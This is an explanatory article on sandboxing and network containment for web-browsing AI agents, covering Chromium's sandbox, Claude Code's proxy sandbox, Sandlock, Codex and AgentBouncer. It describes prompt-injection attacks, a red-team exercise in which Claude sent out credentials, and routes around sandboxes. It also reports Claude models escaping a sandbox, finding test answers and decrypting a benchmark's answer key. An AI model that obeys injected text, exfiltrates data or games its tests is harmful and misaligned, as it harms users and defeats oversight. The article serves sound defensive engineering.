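# Sandboxing and network containment for AI agents that browse the web

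## What a browsing agent can do and what containment limits

A browsing agent is an AI model that operates a web browser in a loop, reading pages and choosing the next action until it finishes a task. People use these agents to fill in forms, book travel and test websites. Some are browser extensions, like Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, and others are built into their own browser, like Perplexity's Comet. Developers can also build one by connecting a model to browser-automation software.

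A browsing agent reads pages written by strangers and acts with whatever access its user or developer has given it. Containment means limiting that access by technical means. Its basic tool is the sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact, regardless of what the program tries to do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. The upper bound on that damage is the agent's "blast radius". Better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood of failure, but the blast radius has grown with each new ability and permission. Anthropic's engineers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which they would have refused to do a year earlier.

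### The agent loop

The model itself never touches the browser. It takes in text and images and puts out text, and a separate program, which Anthropic calls the executor, does the clicking. As Anthropic's *Browser use tool* documents it, the loop runs like this:

1. The executor captures the page, either as a screenshot or as structure. The structure is a text listing of links, buttons and text boxes taken from the accessibility tree, which browsers maintain for screen readers. Each element carries a short reference.
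2. The executor sends the capture to the model, along with the user's task and the record of earlier steps.
3. The model replies with one or more actions: a click, some text to type, a key to press, an address to open.
4. The executor carries out the actions in order, stops at the first that fails, and returns the results. The loop then repeats until the model replies in plain words instead of actions.

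In the documentation's example, a user asks Claude to open example.com/docs and explain how to get started. Claude's first reply contains two actions: opening the address and listing the page's interactive elements. The executor returns five lines, including a link labelled "Getting started" with the reference ref_2, so Claude can click ref_2 without finding the link in a screenshot. When the page's structure doesn't describe the content, as with embedded video or graphics drawn by a script, Claude uses screenshots and pixel coordinates instead. Claude has 27 browser actions by default, and developers can enable four more. These include uploading files and running JavaScript inside the page, which are off by default because they expand what a manipulated page could make Claude do.

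Anthropic's *Computer use tool* applies the same loop to a whole desktop and relies on screenshots alone. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts so that one reply can combine many actions. The developer's software runs these scripts in an isolated browser or desktop.

In all of these designs, the model's output is only a request, which the developer's software can refuse. OpenAI's introductory exercise is about as restrictive as such a design can be. The model sees a fictional parcel-pickup page and has to report the locker number. The software allows only screenshots and left clicks inside the rectangle of a single control, and it blocks all of the page's network requests.

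Rules that limit an agent's actions are easy to write for one known page but very hard to write for the whole web. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same function call for a click may open an email or delete it, depending on what is under the pointer. An agent whose tools have names like "send email" is easier to police, because the software can tell from the tool's name what the action will do.

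### Prompt injection in a logged-in browser

Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it so that the model follows it as an instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a soup recipe, and the recipe's author has added a line in small grey type telling AI assistants to finish with a poem about leeks. The injection works if the agent includes the poem. The author does not need to break into a computer, because the model treats the added line as a request, just as it treats the user's message.

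In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) traces the problem to how models take in text. A model receives the user's request and the web page as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text it processes, and it cannot reliably weigh an instruction by its source. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which someone tries to talk a model into producing output that its maker forbids. He argues that developers who confuse the two treat prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's vendor and ignore the danger to their own users.

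Browsing agents are badly exposed to prompt injection. Anthropic says that every page, embedded document, advertisement and dynamically loaded script could carry malicious instructions. An attacker doesn't need to own the site to plant them. Meng and colleagues assume an attacker who controls only a product review on Amazon or the title of an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

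How much harm follows depends on what the agent can reach. A website typically recognises a returning user by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores at login and sends with later requests. An agent working in that browser sends the same cookies, so the site treats its clicks as the user's own. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib reported a vulnerability of this kind in Comet in August 2025. They wrote that the assistant had the user's full privileges on every site where the user had logged in, which could include a bank, an employer's systems and private email. Security researchers call this ambient authority, which means that the agent gets its privileges from the session without anyone granting them for the task.

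A person reading a recipe may have the same logins open as an agent, but would not visit their bank's site because the recipe told them to. David Kohlbrenner, a computer scientist quoted by the University of Washington, said that agents remain open to attacks "that human users wouldn't fall for". Browsers' older protections don't make up for this weakness. The same-origin policy stops one site's page from reading another's, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, found that in several products it was only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection.

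### The three conditions for data theft

Prompt injection can lead to data theft when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to exfiltrate data, meaning to send it to someone who should not have it. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

Meng and colleagues observe that a browser supplies all three with only its ordinary tools for viewing and operating pages. Most of the web is untrusted content, and the private data is behind the user's logins. That data reaches the model more readily than users may expect. Anthropic warns that anything visible in a tab where Claude is working is captured in screenshots and becomes part of the conversation.

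People tend to underestimate the third condition. Sending an email or submitting a form obviously transmits data, but Willison notes that any web request can do so, even one that only loads an image. Opening an address sends that address to the server, and an address can contain text. An agent that only reads pages can therefore still send information out.

Willison advises users to avoid the combination altogether. Someone assembling tools one at a time can do this by leaving one out, but the advice is harder to follow with a browsing agent, which needs both untrusted content and outgoing requests to browse. Users and developers can still narrow each condition. Anthropic suggests a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts, which removes most of the private data. Restricting the agent to a few sites reduces both the hostile text it reads and the places it can send data.

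The test covers only data theft. An agent hijacked by prompt injection could still delete a mailbox or place an order, even if it had no way to send data to the attacker.

### Three sources of risk

Attackers are only one of the dangers that containment has to deal with. Anthropic sorts the risks into three groups.

User misuse occurs when a user, maliciously or carelessly, instructs the agent to do something harmful. A user might tell the agent to bypass a check they find annoying, or to run a destructive command they do not understand.

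In model misbehaviour, the agent takes a harmful action that no one requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and work out which benchmark they were running on to decrypt its answer key. *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026) describes a milder case. Willison had asked Claude Fable 5, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, to find the cause of a stray scrollbar, and had walked away from his desk. A few minutes later he watched it open a window in his regular Firefox and navigate to the faulty dialog, though he had never told it to automate a browser. This caused no harm, but a person's regular browser usually holds their logins. Anthropic does not expect this risk simply to fade as models improve, because more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also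 better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

External attackers make up the third group. They use prompt injection, and they also mount conventional attacks on the software around the model.

Some defences work regardless of where the threat comes from. Anthropic notes that if a password never enters the sandbox, no user, inventive model or attacker can cause it to leak from there.

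### What a model tends to do and what it is able to do

The password example belongs to one of two kinds of defence. The other kind acts on the model's behaviour through training, standing instructions, and classifiers, which are models that scan incoming text or proposed actions for signs of trouble. Anthropic's engineers say these defences influence what an agent tends to do without changing what it can do.

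Behavioural defences have become very good. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when extra safeguards were switched on. Without the safeguards, 3.7% of attacks succeeded. In a general injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against the previous model, Opus 4.8.

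These figures weaken any claim that injection makes browsing agents unusable, but they do not guarantee safety. Zero successes in 129 independent trials would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 2.3%, and real attackers are not limited to a fixed test set. On another Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic reports that the success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 rises from roughly 0.1% for a single attempt to 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapt to the model's responses. A year earlier, Willison had criticized products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, writing that this is a failing grade in web security.

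Asking a person to approve each step is not a reliable safeguard. Claude Code originally asked before every file change, command or network connection, and users approved about 93% of the prompts. The more prompts they saw, the less carefully they reviewed each one. Anthropic has since handed many of these approvals to a classifier, which blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands but lets through about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. The classifier is a behavioural defence rather than a hard barrier because it relies on a model's judgement, even though it can stop an action before it happens.

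An enforced limit is a fixed rule applied by ordinary software, so the wording of a web page cannot change it. It can still fail if the rule permits too much or the code that applies it contains mistakes. Anthropic found that well-tested components held up across its products, while the failures were in parts it had built itself. Limits also make an agent less useful by restricting what it can reach. Anthropic recommends setting the boundary first and then steering the model's behaviour inside it, and the error rates above support that order.

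Engineers can limit an agent at several layers. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can restrict which files a program can access and which requests it can make to the kernel, using Linux features such as chroot, namespaces and seccomp. A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, isolates the agent from everything on the real machine except what the operator chooses to share. A network checkpoint outside the sandbox can restrict which servers the agent contacts. The browser can restrict which sites' data the agent reads or acts on during a task. A website can limit the account the agent uses, or publish a description of what each request does so that other software can allow some requests and block the rest.

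### Proxies, allowlists and encrypted traffic

The network checkpoint is usually a proxy, a program that relays requests and can allow, refuse, alter or record them. It commonly uses an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, and refuses requests to any others. This works only if all traffic leaving the sandbox has to go through the proxy.

Encryption limits what a proxy can check. Nearly all web traffic now uses TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind addresses that begin with "https". The browser and the website agree on secret keys when they connect, and after that no machine between them can read what they exchange.

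A proxy that does not decrypt this traffic can still observe the host name, such as mail.example.com, because the browser has to tell the proxy where to connect. It can also observe the timing of the traffic and the volume in each direction, but not which page the agent opened, the cookies it sent, the words it typed into a form, or the site's reply. The proxy can therefore restrict the agent to mail.example.com, but it cannot let the agent read mail there while blocking it from sending any. Traffic volume is not enough to identify sending, because 40 kilobytes of outgoing data could be a saved draft or a file being sent to a stranger.

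The proxy has to decrypt traffic to inspect more of it. The operator configures the sandbox to trust certificates that the proxy issues. The proxy then poses as the website, reads each request, and opens its own encrypted connection to the real site. This allows rules to cover the particular page, the type of request and the account in use. However, the proxy also handles passwords and private messages in readable form, which makes it a valuable target. Some programs also refuse to connect when they receive an unexpected certificate.

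Many allowlists check only the host name, so they can seem safer than they are. With such a list, permitting a host permits every function it offers, including any that accept uploads into someone else's account. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a grant of capability. It had thought of its own list as a filter on destinations until files left a sandbox through an address that the list correctly permitted.

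## The Chromium sandbox: an empty root directory and a system-call filter

Many browsing agents drive Google Chrome or another browser built on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Chromium's developers added a sandbox long before browsing agents existed, to protect people's computers from hostile web pages. An agent that uses Chromium gets this protection too, unless someone has switched it off.

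The sandbox limits what an attacker can do by exploiting a bug in the browser. The browser has to interpret the scripts, images, fonts and video in web pages. If its image decoder contains a memory error, a specially made image may let an attacker run their own code inside the browser. Without a sandbox, that code would have the permissions of the user who started the browser, so it could read that user's files and start other programs.

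### The browser process and the renderers

Chromium divides its work among several processes, which are running programs with separate memory. The browser process has the user's ordinary rights, while the renderer processes, which interpret web pages, have very few. Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* explains that renderers process untrusted input and "are likely to be compromised". The restrictions are meant to limit what attackers can do after taking over a renderer.

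A renderer that needs something from outside the sandbox must request it from the browser process. For example, when a user attaches a photo to a form, the browser process shows the file picker and gives the renderer access to the chosen photo but not to the rest of the folder.

On Linux, two layers of restrictions enforce this arrangement on renderers. The first cuts a renderer off from files, other processes and the network. The second limits which requests it can make to the kernel. Because the kernel enforces the first layer, an attacker could undo that layer by exploiting a kernel bug. The second layer makes this harder by reducing the amount of kernel code the attacker can reach from the renderer.

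### Why chroot needs namespaces

Chroot is a Unix operation that makes a process treat one directory as the root of the file system. If a process has /srv/box as its root and tries to open /home/ana/letter.txt, the kernel looks for /srv/box/home/ana/letter.txt. If /srv/box is empty, the lookup fails.

Chroot is a weak boundary on its own. According to the Linux man-pages' *chroot(2)*, the call changes one part of how the kernel looks up paths "and does nothing else", and is not intended for security. Files that the process has already opened stay open, its current directory can still be outside the new root, and a process with administrator rights can escape. Chroot also doesn't restrict access to the network or other processes, so a program in an empty directory could still send data to an outside server.

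Namespaces restrict much of what chroot does not. A namespace is a Linux feature that gives a process its own view of files, processes or the network. A renderer in its own process namespace cannot see programs running outside that namespace, and one in a new, empty network namespace has no direct network connection to anything outside it.

Chromium originally set all this up with a small helper program. The helper is a "setuid" program, meaning that it runs with administrator (root) rights no matter who starts it. Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox* describes what it does:

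1. It enters new process and network namespaces.
2. It uses chroot to move into an empty, read-only directory.
3. It marks itself so that ordinary programs cannot attach a debugger to it.
4. It drops all the capabilities it inherited. Capabilities are the separate privileges into which Linux divides root's power.
5. It gives up root and continues as the user who started the browser.

A process with root privileges can escape a chroot, but dropping root and its capabilities prevents this. Most programs could not work in an empty root directory. In *Application Sandboxing*, a set of lecture notes, Krzyzanowski (2020) points out that confining a program with chroot usually means building a separate directory tree for the shared libraries it needs. A renderer doesn't need this tree because it gets its files through the browser process.

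Newer versions of Chromium use user namespaces instead of the helper wherever the kernel allows it. The Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)* explains that a process can have different user IDs inside and outside such a namespace. It can therefore remain an ordinary user outside while having enough root privilege inside to create the other namespaces and call chroot. Chromium made this the default in version 43. In version 44, it began giving certain processes their own process namespaces, which also isolates them from one another.

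User namespaces also created a risk by letting ordinary users reach kernel code previously open only to root. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, decided to restrict them program by program. The older setting could only turn them off for the whole system, which might stop an attack but could also break programs that depended on them.

Ubuntu exempts the copy of Chrome installed in the standard location, but Chromium's developers warn that the exemption does not cover builds that people compile or download themselves. This affects people who build agents, because automation tools often download their own copy of the browser. Chromium's developers recommend the old helper as the safest workaround, although they say it may be slightly weaker.

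### How the system-call filter decides

A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file or a network connection. A program can compute on its own, but it needs system calls to affect anything outside its memory. Seccomp is the Linux feature that restricts which system calls a process may make.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, many of the kernel's system calls go unused for a program's entire lifetime. Blocking these unused calls doesn't affect the program, and it leaves an attacker fewer potential bugs to exploit.

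The filter is a short program that the process hands to the kernel, usually just after starting. From then on, the kernel handles each system call as follows:

1. It pauses the call and runs the filter.
2. The filter receives the number that identifies the call, the call's arguments, and the processor architecture. It needs the architecture because the same number can stand for different calls on different systems.
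3. The filter returns an action. It can allow the call, refuse it with an error code, pass the decision to another program, or kill the process, among other options.
4. The kernel carries out the action. If the process has several filters, the kernel follows the strictest answer.

Any processes that the filtered process starts inherit its filters, so it cannot escape them by launching a helper.

Chromium (2013) publishes the baseline filter on which its renderer filter builds. These are some of its rules on an ordinary 64-bit PC:

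| System call | What the program wants to do | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| read, write | Use a file or channel that is already open | Allows it |
| open, openat | Open a file by name | Returns an error |
| execve | Run a different program | Returns an error |
| socket, connect | Set up a network connection | Returns an error |
| clone | Start a thread or a new process | Allows threads, returns an error for processes |
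| clone3 | The same, with the settings stored in memory | Returns an error that makes the program try clone |
| ptrace | Inspect or control another process | Crashes the renderer |
| mount, chroot | Rearrange the file system | Crashes the renderer |

The filter returns an error for calls that ordinary code can safely do without. For example, it refuses sendfile, which copies data between files, because a program can use read and write instead. It crashes the process on any call it does not recognise. Chromium's developers therefore need a complete list of the calls that their own code and all its libraries might make. They say the list is difficult to produce, and they depend on extensive testing to find omissions.

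Some rules depend on a system call's arguments. For example, ioctl performs many different operations on devices and files, and one of its arguments is a number that selects the operation. On desktop Linux, Chromium's renderer filter permits three of these numbers and crashes the process on any other.

This works because the argument is a plain number. A file name is passed as a pointer, the address in memory where the name is stored, and a seccomp filter cannot read memory at that address. The filter can therefore block all attempts to open files, but it cannot allow files from one folder and refuse the rest. The kernel's developers imposed this limit on purpose, because another thread in the same program could otherwise replace the name after the filter checked it and before the kernel used it. Chromium refuses clone3 because that call passes its settings through a pointer, whereas clone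 passes the important ones as numbers.

The kernel documentation states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." Chromium's developers say they keep the first layer as well because it is hard to work out everything that a set of permitted calls makes possible. One process might be able to tamper with another through an apparently harmless request, such as opening one of the special files that describe running processes. The first layer puts those processes out of reach. It also cuts off the network, which the developers found difficult to do reliably with a filter.

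Chromium doesn't protect all its processes equally. The one that operates the graphics card relies on a seccomp filter for both layers.

### Running the browser in a container

Developers often run an agent's browser in a container, a packaged environment that has its own files and namespaces but shares the host's kernel. Docker is the best-known container tool. Containers can interfere with Chromium's sandbox because they may block Chromium from creating the namespaces it needs.

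Puppeteer is a library for controlling Chrome from a program. According to *Troubleshoot Puppeteer*, on Google's Chrome for Developers site, Chrome crashes with the message "No usable sandbox!" if the host does not support a sandbox. The developer can configure the host to support one, or start Chrome with the option --no-sandbox if they "absolutely trust" the content they open.

Configuring the host may not be enough when Chrome runs in Docker. In a post titled *Xenial Kernel Does Not Appear to Have Sandbox Capabilities*, a user of the forum for Travis CI, a software-testing service, quoted Puppeteer's Docker instructions, which were to start the container with an extra privilege, SYS_ADMIN, so that Chrome could create its namespaces. SYS_ADMIN is one of the broadest capabilities in Linux, so granting it lets the browser's sandbox work but loosens the container around it. A forum post is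 weak evidence for how current versions behave.

The --no-sandbox option avoids the problem by turning off both of Chromium's layers. The container still separates the browser from the host, but nothing isolates a renderer from the rest of the container. An attacker who took over a renderer could read the browser's stored cookies for every site, along with any passwords or access keys the developer had left in the container. They could also open network connections without going through the browser.

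Chromium's developers say that nobody should use the option on the open web. Browsing agents can rarely meet Google's condition of absolute trust, though one that only tests its developer's own website might. An attacker would also find little to take in a container that holds no logins or secrets and that the developer deletes after each task. Even then, the attacker would have an easier route to the kernel that the container shares with the host.

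### Harmful clicks look like ordinary ones

Chromium's sandbox protects the computer from a hostile page. It does nothing about an agent that misuses a website through ordinary clicks.

Suppose an injected instruction causes an agent to click "Delete all" in the user's webmail. The executor passes the click to the browser, which passes it to the renderer displaying the mail. The page's own script then initiates a request to the mail server. A more privileged process sends that request with the user's cookies, and the server deletes the mail.

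During all this, the renderer only needs to read and write on channels that were already open, which the filter allows. The filter receives a number for the channel, a memory address and a length, so it cannot distinguish a message that will delete a mailbox from one that will mark an email as read. The network namespace makes no difference either, because the renderer does not open the connection itself.

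A stricter filter would not solve this. A person's clicks take the same route as an agent's, so blocking it would break the browser. The filter also could not recognise the harmful click, because system calls don't show which site and account the agent is using or what the button does. The damage also happens on the mail provider's server, where a rule in the user's kernel has no effect.

The sandbox doesn't cover the agent's other tools. The executor runs outside the renderers with whatever rights its developer gave it, so if it can run shell commands, Chromium's system-call filter doesn't apply to them.

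### Sandlock: a sandbox for the agent's commands

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, May 2026) describes a Linux sandbox for those commands. It is designed for agents that work on a developer's own machine, where a model may install a package or run a script that nobody has reviewed. The machine probably also holds the developer's source code and login keys. The sandbox needs no administrator rights, which many developers lack on their work computers.

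Sandlock combines seccomp with Landlock, a newer Linux feature that lets any process restrict itself. The process lists the kinds of access it wants to control, then adds rules for what to permit, such as reading and running files under /usr (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). The kernel refuses all other access of those kinds. The process can add restrictions later but can never remove any, and the processes it starts inherit them. Landlock can therefore allow access to one folder and refuse access to another, which a seccomp filter cannot do. Chromium's developers would like to use Landlock but don't yet.

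Wang and Zheng separate rules that can be set in advance from decisions that depend on what the command does. Landlock and an ordinary seccomp filter enforce the fixed rules inside the kernel. For the rest, the filter passes the decision to a supervisor program that runs outside the sandbox.

When the policy names particular hosts, the filter cannot decide whether to allow a connection, because the address is behind a pointer that it cannot follow. The kernel therefore holds the call while the supervisor copies the address and checks the copy against an allowlist. If the address is on the list, the supervisor makes the connection itself, using its own copy and a duplicate of the command's socket, the endpoint for network traffic. Changing the original address after the check cannot redirect the connection, because the kernel never rereads it.

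The supervisor can also send web traffic through a local proxy that applies rules to the type of request, the host and the path. The proxy can apply these rules to encrypted traffic only if the command trusts the sandbox's certificate.

Developers can tighten the rules while a command is running. If an installation script needs the network but the tests after it don't, the developer's software can withdraw network access when the tests begin. Sandlock can also hold back changes to files until the developer decides whether to keep them. It can't do the same for network requests, which can't be taken back once sent.

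#### Speed and tests

Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to the time a command takes to start. Wang and Zheng ran a command that only prints text 20 times on a six-core Linux machine and report the median. The command took about 6 milliseconds in total with Sandlock, and Docker was roughly 44 times slower. They give typical startup times of about 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap, a lighter sandboxing tool, and 100 to 200 milliseconds for gVisor and small virtual machines.

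These delays add up because agents run many short commands. At 30 commands a minute, Docker without root, which has a reported startup time of 300 milliseconds, would spend nine seconds of every minute starting up. Sandlock would spend about a fifth of a second.

Sandlock had no measurable effect on the throughput of Redis, a database. Messages that pass through the supervisor are slower. For example, a small exchange between two sandboxed programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20. The delay is unlikely to slow an agent noticeably, since a single request to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second.

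The evidence for security is more limited. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a file outside the permitted folders and connecting to a host not on the allowlist, and Sandlock behaved correctly in all ten. The checks show that the rules work as written against a program that makes straightforward requests, but not how well Sandlock would resist someone trying to break out. The compatibility tests covered Python, Node and two common build and test tools, but no browser.

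#### What Sandlock leaves out

Wang and Zheng assume that the kernel and the supervisor are sound. They exclude kernel bugs, attackers who already have privileges on the machine, side channels (which leak information through clues such as timing), and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. Sandlock's memory limit, for example, counts the memory a program requests through certain system calls, so it can stop a buggy program but not necessarily a hostile one. Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine for services that run code from many mutually hostile customers.

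Sandlock sends UDP traffic, such as host name lookups, through the supervisor because Landlock had no rules for UDP at the time. Salaün's October 2026 Landlock documentation includes rules for UDP ports, capabilities and namespace creation. A later version of Sandlock could move some checks from the supervisor into the kernel, but rules for particular hosts would still need the supervisor because Landlock only distinguishes ports.

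Wang and Zheng also concede that no sandbox around a single process can break Willison's lethal trifecta, since a legitimate step often needs private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate. They propose splitting a task into stages, each with its own sandbox, and connecting them with one-way pipes. A stage that reads untrusted text can then run without network access, which is given only to a stage that never sees that text. A hijacked stage still has only the access the developer gave it.

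The stages do not check what passes through the pipes, so a hijacked stage can still send misleading text to the next one. The developer also has to find a sensible place to divide the task. This is feasible for a job like summarising a downloaded file but much harder for a browsing agent, which reads a page, decides what to click and then sends a request based on what it read.

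## Claude Code's sandbox: no network except through an outside proxy

Claude Code runs shell commands on a developer's own machine, the situation Sandlock is meant for. Anthropic ships a sandbox for these commands, but users have to turn it on. A sandboxed command has no network connection of its own. It can reach the network only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and checks each destination against an allowlist.

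### Approval fatigue

Within weeks of launching Claude Code, Anthropic noticed that users were tiring of its permission prompts and that they approved about 93% of them. The company built the sandbox in response.

Most requests were probably harmless, so that rate does not prove that users were careless. But a rare harmful request appears in the same dialog as all the others. Experienced users let Claude act without approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted it more often. They had moved from checking each step to watching for problems, which works only if they notice the problems.

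With the sandbox on, Claude Code can run a command without asking for permission, because the operating system limits what the command can do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that this cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. That figure does not measure how many attacks the sandbox stops or whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully.

### One request on Linux

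On Linux, Claude Code relies on bubblewrap, an open-source tool that starts a program in its own namespaces without needing administrator rights. Suppose Claude runs "npm install", which downloads software packages from registry.npmjs.org. As Anthropic documents the design, the request travels like this:

1. Claude Code starts the command in a network namespace that has no connection to the developer's network. It also sets environment variables, which are settings that a program can read when it starts, to direct the command's web traffic to the proxy.
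2. The npm program reads these variables and asks the proxy to connect to registry.npmjs.org.
3. A relay program called socat helps carry the request out of the sandbox through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. The socket appears as a file, so a program can use it without a network connection.
4. The proxy, outside the sandbox, compares the host name with its lists of allowed and denied domains.
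5. If the name passes, the proxy looks up its address. It refuses names that lead only to the developer's own machine or to certain other local addresses, where private services may be listening.
6. The proxy connects to the registry and relays the encrypted data in both directions.

The allowlist starts empty. When a command needs a new host, it waits while the user decides whether to allow the host for that session or permanently. In auto mode, where a classifier handles approvals, Claude names the hosts that each command needs and the classifier reviews them along with the command. The classifier's approval expires when the command ends. A stricter setting refuses every unlisted host without asking.

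A program that ignores the environment variables can't connect, because it has no other route to the network. Most database drivers and plain ssh, a tool for logging in to other machines, fail this way even when the host is on the allowlist. To get around this, a developer can exempt a tool from the sandbox, but the exempted command then runs with the developer's full access to files and the network.

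On macOS, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, the operating system's built-in sandbox framework. By default, Seatbelt's rules block every connection except the one to the proxy, rather than giving the command an empty network. The proxy listens on a local network port rather than a Unix socket, according to the guide *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime*. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs. Elsewhere on Windows, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox.

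### Why file limits and network limits need each other

By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added. It can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the developer lists the ones to hide. The network limit is therefore the main protection for secrets. Without it, a hijacked agent could send an attacker the developer's SSH keys, which give access to other machines.

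The file limits also protect the network limits. Programs outside the sandbox run with the user's full rights, and many load settings or startup scripts from files. If a sandboxed command could alter those files, one of those programs might later carry out an attacker's instructions with unrestricted network access. Claude Code blocks changes to its own settings, shell startup files and some Git files, even inside the project folder. Developers can turn off the file limits and keep the network limits, but Anthropic advises this only for work that developers trust not to widen its own access.

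An internal exercise in February 2026 tested what happens when the dangerous instruction comes from the user. A researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup, but one step asked Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that defences acting on the model could not help, because nothing looks abnormal when the user types the instruction, and that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would work.

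The sandbox's current defaults would only partly protect against such a trick. The command could still read the credentials, and in an interactive session the prompt to approve the new host might go to the employee the researcher had fooled. Hiding the credentials file or refusing all unlisted hosts would close that gap.

### Host names, decryption and exceptions

The proxy does not decrypt traffic by default, so it cannot inspect what a command sends to an allowed host. Anthropic warns that broad allowlist entries such as github.com can allow data exfiltration. The proxy also relies on the host name the command supplies, and Anthropic acknowledges that sandboxed code may be able to exploit this to reach hosts that are not on the allowlist.

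An experimental setting makes the proxy decrypt traffic to protect credentials. The command receives a placeholder instead of a real access token, and the proxy swaps in the real token only on requests to hosts the developer has chosen. The setting adds no content filtering, so developers who want to inspect what a command sends have to supply their own proxy and make programs in the sandbox trust its certificate. Claude Code's domain lists and approval prompts do not apply to traffic that this proxy handles, so a carelessly configured replacement could be weaker than the original.

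The network limit has also failed because of an ordinary bug. Claude Code's sandbox is built on an open-source package called the sandbox runtime. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* records that early versions did not properly enforce network limits when the policy named no allowed domains. Users who left the list empty, presumably to block all network access, might not have been protected. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 0.0.16 after an outside report. The case fits the company's observation that its own components tend to fail before established ones do.

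Another weakness is that Claude Code decides, from outside the sandbox, whether to run each command inside it. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. Depending on the settings, the retry needs approval from the user or a classifier, or runs without review. Anthropic concedes that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval could allow a command to run outside the sandbox this way. Administrators can disable these retries. If the sandbox is unavailable, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, but administrators can make it refuse to start instead.

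### The browser remains outside

The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages run outside it. So do local MCP servers, which are add-on programs that give an agent tools through the Model Context Protocol. The web-fetching tool follows separate permission rules, not the sandbox's domain allowlist.

Claude Code can also operate Chrome through the Claude in Chrome extension. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome* identifies the browser tools as an MCP server named claude-in-chrome, which places them outside the sandbox. The browser is also outside the sandbox. It is the user's ordinary Chrome, and Claude can open any site where the user is already signed in.

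If a developer lets sandboxed commands reach only registry.npmjs.org, the proxy blocks any command that tries to send data to another site. Claude could still open that site in Chrome and type the same data into a form, because Chrome's traffic doesn't go through the proxy.

The Chrome extension has its own settings for which sites Claude can browse, click on and type into. However, Anthropic notes that when auto mode's classifier approves a browser action, the extension skips its site check for that action, unless the user's rules block at least one site. Claude Code refuses to upload files that the session is not allowed to read, or files whose name or folder suggests they hold credentials. A downloaded project cannot turn on browser access through its settings file, so just opening someone else's code does not connect Claude to a logged-in browser.

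Anthropic considers the command sandbox insufficient for unattended work. It recommends running the entire Claude Code process inside either the sandbox runtime, a container, or a virtual machine, which also confines the file tools and local MCP servers. The user's own Chrome would still run outside that boundary as a separate program.

To confine the browser, a developer would have to run it inside the boundary too. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes a container with no external network and a single shared socket that leads to a proxy on the host machine. A browser in such a container could reach the web only through the proxy, like npm in the earlier example. However, the proxy would need a fairly long allowlist because web pages often load material from several hosts, and the agent could send data to any host on the list.

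### Codex cloud: limits on the type of request

OpenAI's coding agent Codex can work in the cloud. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the setup scripts that prepare a cloud task have full internet access, but access is off by default once the agent takes over. The agent can still use packages that the scripts downloaded. A malicious package could use the network during setup.

Developers who turn on the connection can allow every domain, write their own list or start from a preset of about 70 domains that programmers commonly need. Some of these are narrow, such as crates.io, which distributes packages for the Rust language, but others are as broad as github.com, google.com and microsoft.com.

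Codex can also restrict requests by method, the word at the start of a request that specifies what the server should do. GET retrieves a page or file, and POST usually submits data. Developers can permit only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. OpenAI gives the example of a bug report containing a command that would post a programmer's latest commit message to an outside server. The method rule would block this request even if the server's domain were on the allowlist.

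A proxy rule that allows GET requests but blocks POST is stricter than a host-name filter alone, since it can let an agent read a site but not submit forms. It cannot prevent all exfiltration, because a GET request can carry data in its URL. It would also block many browsing tasks, since logging in or placing an order normally requires POST.

### AgentBouncer: judging each request

A fixed rule cannot take into account why an agent is making a request. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) proposes forcing all traffic through a point where software can block it, then asking a language model to decide whether to allow each request.

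AgentBouncer uses seccomp to pause system calls that involve files, networks or other programs. It refuses any direct connection to an outside host, so programs have to use its proxy. The proxy decrypts each web request and extracts the method, the full address and the body, which is the data the request carries.

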